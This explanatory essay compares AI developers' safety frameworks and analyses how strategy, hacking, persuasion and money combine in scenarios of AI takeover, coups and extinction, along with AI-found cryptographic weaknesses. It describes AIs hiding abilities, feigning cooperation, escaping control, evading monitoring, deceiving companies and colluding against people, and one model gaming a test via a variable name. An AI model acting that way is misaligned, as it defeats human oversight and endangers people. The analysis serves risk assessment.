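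OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new (nobody could have caused the same harm with older tools), and either immediate or impossible to undo. The experiments with canvassers and debaters show that persuasion is measurable. The last condition is a better argument for not tracking it, since opinions usually change slowly and most of the effect of one conversation wears off within months.

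That argument works for elections but not for Bostrom's gatekeeper, who only has to give in once. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thought this didn't let OpenAI "off the hook". Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

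The framework still covers persuasion in one place. OpenAI has a second list, called "research categories", for abilities it studies without setting thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, and OpenAI's definition includes tricking people when necessary.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. Its threshold for harm is also far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets levels only for the other three risks. For manipulation, it prefers to watch for misuse after release. This is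 sensible for influence campaigns, which leave many traces because they need many conversations, but it would do little about a model that had to persuade only one employee.

### What the other frameworks cover

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) singles out the same four risks as OpenAI's newer document. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It leaves companies to define their own risk levels. It also lists abilities they should consider as sources of risk, including long-term planning and strategizing.

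Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five categories of risk: weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "advanced autonomy", which means doing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. Microsoft rates each risk low, medium, high or critical, and aims to reduce it to medium or low before release. To save effort, it first runs general tests of skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and looks more closely only at models that do well. It picks tests on which the best models typically score under 70%, so that scores have room to rise. It also excludes tests of practical applications, such as predicting financial markets, which rules out some of the most direct evidence of strategic and economic ability.

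Google DeepMind, which already had thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research, added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, a few months after OpenAI dropped its own. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for weapons and AI research but committed the company only to further study of hacking. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report of July 2025 covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The report set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk in each area.

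In the table, deception doesn't count as strategizing, and "no threshold" means that a developer mentions or tests a capability, or covers part of it under another heading, but doesn't set a separate threshold for it.

| Capability | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google DeepMind (2025) | Anthropic (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | No threshold | No threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | No threshold |
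| Social manipulation | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Companies set it |
| Economic productivity | No threshold | No threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Technology research | Weapons only | Weapons only | Weapons only | Weapons only | Weapons only | Weapons only |
| Hacking | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Companies set it |
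| Intelligence amplification | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold |

All five developers have a threshold for AI research and four have one for hacking, but none has one for strategizing or economic productivity. OpenAI's highest level for loss of control comes closest to covering these. A model at that level would outdo the world's leading experts on varied, open-ended projects, follow detailed plans without being detected, and acquire resources while people tried to stop it. This fairly describes Bostrom's power-seeking agent. OpenAI says these levels may still change substantially, except those for the risks of AI self-improvement.

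### Should the list be longer?

There are good reasons to test for only a few capabilities. Hacking and biological weapons have obvious victims, so it is fairly clear what a threshold is meant to prevent. It is much less clear when good forecasting becomes dangerous. Economic productivity is even less suited to a threshold, because it is what customers pay for, and the company would trigger the threshold whenever it made a better product.

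Good tests also take a lot of work. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for its newest biology tests, which use unpublished laboratory data. It retired an older test partly because some versions of the model had used a variable's name to work out how many answers were correct. Safeguards also take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and one part of its search for ways around Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of one chip running for 23 years. A company that spread the same staff over twice as many categories might handle all of them badly.

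OpenAI warns in its framework that a model good at both hacking and long-range autonomy could get past the company's monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk, but the framework sets a threshold only for hacking. Its definitions also leave a gap. One research category covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources, but only without using abilities from the three tracked areas. A model that rented its computers with stolen money would fall outside this category. OpenAI would have to catch it through the hacking threshold, which doesn't measure how well a model manages its finances.

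Companies can also test too few models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Fortune, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use. The criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI generally exempts fine-tuned models if the original was below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant gain in ability. That gain may be hard to foresee, because extra training is one of the main ways to bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses. OpenAI tests a model again when it first lets customers fine-tune it, if fine-tuning could plausibly take the model past a threshold.

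Competition could weaken the existing thresholds. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own safeguards. It would have to say so publicly, judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition would require little if the competitor had hardly any safeguards.

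Companies could measure strategy and earning power without first deciding what score is too high. For every major model, they could publish its forecasting record, its results against strong opponents in an unfamiliar strategy game, and its profit from a simulated business after all costs. Outside researchers already run all three kinds of test, and most cost far less than a search for new flaws in a browser. A sudden jump in any of these scores would be a reason to re-examine a model that was just below the threshold for hacking.

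## How risk analyses combine the capabilities

Companies mostly set thresholds for one capability at a time, but an AI trying to seize power would have to use several together. How worrying a high score is therefore depends on how that capability relates to the others. Three relations matter most:

- Conversion: a system uses one capability to gain another, or what the other would have brought it. A good hacker can steal money instead of earning it.
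- Substitution: either of two capabilities will do the same job. A confined AI could talk its way out or hack its way out.
- Joint necessity: a plan needs several capabilities and fails without any one of them. Robbing a bank online takes both a way in and a way to move the money before anybody notices.

### One capability that produces the rest

Bostrom's own takeover scenario depends on conversion. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes its four phases:

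1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI", which gives them more and more help in improving it.
2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence rises very fast. It may develop all the superpowers it still lacks.
3. Covert preparation: it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes from human control if it has to.
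4. Overt implementation: it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

A tester might correctly find in the first phase that the AI is bad at hacking and persuasion, but would learn little about what it could do after the second phase. By then, the AI might be hiding its abilities.

Nobody has observed the second phase. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed fits the first phase, when people still direct the research. The scenario also assumes that an AI good at AI research can give its successors any other skill. This seems likely for hacking, which a system can practise inside a computer, but less likely for long-range strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a plan worked.

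Bostrom also asks how much capability an agent would need if it had no opponents. He imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival and free of internal conflict. A set of capabilities meets his threshold if such an agent could use it to take over much of the reachable universe. The threshold appears to be low, since humanity's present intelligence or some sets of narrow skills would be enough. Most of the difficulty in taking power must then come from opponents, which many capability tests leave out.

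### Routes that need less

Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes many routes, any one of which could end in disaster, rather than a single detailed story. A single story is easy to dismiss because every added detail makes it less likely.

Bostrom calls world domination a decisive strategic advantage, but some combinations of capabilities lead to less than that. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. An AI could reach that level with fewer or weaker capabilities than it would need for world domination.

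It might not have to escape either, because human decisions could substitute for skill at hacking. Its developers could release it to make money, to keep up with competitors or because they trusted it. Or it could stay confined and effectively run a company, if its advice had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

Sotala also questions whether an AI would wait until it was sure to win. As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance after another year of preparation. If there is a 75% chance that a rival AI will strike first and ruin its plans, waiting lowers its chance of success to 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%. The AI does better by acting now, although it will probably fail, and a failed attempt could still kill millions of people.

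Holden Karnofsky (2022), in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, substitutes numbers for superhuman skill. He assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training calculations / calculations one copy needs per year

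As an illustration, if training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ per second, the computing power used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He assumed that the system would arrive around 2036 and that a later date would raise the number. An earlier date would presumably lower it. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

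Running more copies of an agent can make up for a lack of skill only when the work can be divided among them. A hundred million copies could search software for flaws or hold a hundred million conversations, but they wouldn't necessarily make a wise decision in a nuclear crisis. They would also share the original's blind spots, so a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool most of them.

### What extinction would require

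A 2025 study by the research organization RAND emphasizes that an AI would need several capabilities together to threaten human survival. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

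Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged extinction possible, through engineered pandemics or extremely potent greenhouse gases, but immensely difficult. An AI would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
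- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse

Only persuasion comes directly from Bostrom's list. The objective is a propensity, not a capability. Control of a factory could come from several capabilities, since an AI could hack the factory, buy it or persuade its managers. So even if an AI must meet every top-level requirement, it can sometimes use different capabilities to meet the same one.

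The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to human survival, replied that an AI already in control could make people do much of the killing, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to the problem of reaching isolated survivors, but it assumes the AI has already gained control, which may be the hardest part.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that AI could still cause considerable devastation short of extinction if somebody programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

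*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a few leaders of a government or an AI company could use AI to seize power. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but AI could replace those people. The leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, build in secret loyalties, or keep the systems that are best at weapons development, strategy and hacking for their own use.

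Such people already have money, legal authority and physical access, so the AI wouldn't need any of these, or a desire for power. But the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily have other people check on it, so a coup could also give the AI an opportunity to take power for itself.

| Scenario | Main relation | What would make it much less likely |
|---|---|---|
| One AI improves itself, then takes over | Conversion | Each improvement takes so much more research that progress slows |
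| Several AIs act early | Substitution | Society can survive attacks by AIs of modest ability |
| Many human-level copies cooperate | Numbers substitute for skill | Owners limit the number of copies, or copies refuse to cooperate |
| An AI exterminates humanity | Joint necessity | People keep control of dangerous physical systems |
| A few people seize a state | People supply what the AI lacks | Rival groups have equally good AI, and no leader can change its instructions alone |

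### When mathematics becomes a security problem

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which the internet relies. Each company made its discoveries independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anybody noticed them. The findings are a good example of conversion, because mathematical ability could become an ability to break into systems.

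Much of this cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but known methods of recovering them from the result are extremely slow. Somebody who found a fast way to reverse such a calculation might read private messages or impersonate a website without finding a flaw in any program. A mathematical weakness of this kind can affect every program that uses the same method, while a software flaw usually affects only one.

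A weakness in a code may still be impractical to exploit. Suppose the best known attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and an AI finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is 268 million times faster, but a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If another discovery cut the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. The attacker would still have to obtain the encrypted data, or a chance to use a forged signature, before the target changed its methods.

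Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and had improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the reduced version has fewer rounds than the real one. Neither result affected any system in use at the time.

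The December weaknesses concern cryptography in use, but Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies didn't name the affected methods or explain how they found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell how close the findings are to a practical attack. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than the published evidence.

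On 2 December, US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods. These messages are compatible because replacing cryptography can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing theirs in several years, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027.

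Conversion can also help defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test for such weaknesses partly because finding them early "gives defenders time to act". Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing and installing new ones. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

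The companies are also trying to block the conversion itself, with safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A model could then remain excellent at mathematics without being much use to a codebreaker. But two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third may too, and its safeguards may be weaker.

### The chance that some path is open

An invented example shows how much these relations can matter. An AI has two paths to power. Path A requires strategy, hacking and money, and path B requires strategy, persuasion and technology. Each of the five capabilities has a 50% chance of being good enough.

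If the chances are independent, each path is open with probability 0.5³, or 1/8. Both are open only if the AI has all five capabilities, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 1/32. The chance that at least one is open is therefore

1/8 + 1/8 − 1/32 = 7/32 ≈ 0.22

Now suppose the capabilities rise together, so the AI has either all five or none. The chance that some path is open is then 0.5, although no single capability has become more likely.

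The table changes one assumption at a time. If the capabilities rise together but one is harder to reach than the others, an AI that has that one also has the rest.

| Invented case | Independent | Rising together |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22% | 50% |
| Hacking also brings in enough money | 31% | 50% |
| Defenders close path A | 12.5% | 50% |
| Strategy has only a 10% chance | 4% | 10% |
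| Any one of the five capabilities is enough | 97% | 50% |

According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster that requires several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them, while one that any of several conditions would cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Assuming the conditions are independent makes the danger look too small when all of them are required and too large when any one is enough. RAND's approach is therefore more prone to underestimating the danger, and a long list of separate routes like Sotala's is more prone to overestimating it.

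Strategy matters most in this example because both paths need it. Closing path A reduces the risk much less than making the AI unlikely to be capable of strategy. If the capabilities rise together, closing path A doesn't reduce the risk at all, because an AI that could have taken path A can take path B. Yet none of the five AI developers' policies discussed earlier sets a threshold for strategy.

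### Do the capabilities rise together?

Evidence of uneven abilities counts against the strongest version of the claim that capabilities rise together. GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at breaking into systems but not at avoiding detection, and Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6 Astra at freelance projects but worse than GPT-6.2 Astra on easy questions. Even within persuasion, skill at changing opinions barely predicted skill at getting signatures.

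These differences are mostly between models of about the same age, or between skills at one moment. Over the past year the best systems have improved greatly at forecasting, freelance work, hacking and mathematics. More computing power and better training help with many tasks at once, so it is also a poor assumption that capabilities are independent in a forecast that covers several generations of AI.

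The truth is probably between the two. Weighting them equally in the original example gives a probability of (0.22 + 0.5)/2, or about 36%. We can't tell from the tests whether equal weight is right, because they used different models under different conditions. A better study would run the same tests on every major model for several years, then check whether a model that did unusually well on one also did unusually well on the others.

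Uneven abilities also matter because two capabilities can improve in step while one remains far from the level a plan requires. If strategy and hacking both improve every year but strategy has much further to go, the plan becomes feasible only when strategy reaches the required level. Testers can measure an existing model's capabilities and look for any the plan requires but the model lacks, so they don't need to assume probabilities such as 50%.

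### Intent, access and defence

An AI that could take over might never try. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) treats gaining a decisive advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps. If there is a 22% chance that at least one path to takeover is open, and a 10% chance that the AI would take an open path, the chance of an attempt is about 2%.

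Karnofsky deliberately leaves motives out. He argues that very few things could end civilization if they tried, so anybody building one should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't an estimate of how likely an attempt is. There may also be many such systems, and if 20 of them each had an independent 10% chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), though the others might help stop any that did. In a coup, the motive would come from the people using the AI.

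The objection about resources and physical access is stronger. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued that even an AI that only traded shares could become dangerously rich. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let a single trader dominate them. Money gives its owner power only while other people accept it and respect the owner's property, and a government can freeze an account much faster than it can take apart a factory.

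Cold Takes answers that AIs could recruit people to rent property and computers for them, so that their base would officially belong to humans. The AIs could also deceive a company into thinking that its computers were doing ordinary work. Robots may also make physical access easier. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Somebody would first have to build and sell those robots, and good security could keep an attacker from changing their software.

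Defenders will improve too. In August 2026, more than 100 companies and organizations signed a letter saying that they had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The letter also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When a plan has several requirements that must all be met, defenders can stop it by blocking any one of them, but an attacker who fails at one route can try another.

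Barak and Edelman expect people assisted by AI to remain serious competition for an AI acting alone. Cold Takes replies that a balance of power between AI systems won't protect people if the systems cooperate against them. For a takeover to happen this way, systems from rival companies would also have to prefer each other's success to their users'. To test for this, testers could have one company's model defend a simulated network, have another company's model attack it and offer the defender a deal, and record how often the defender accepts.
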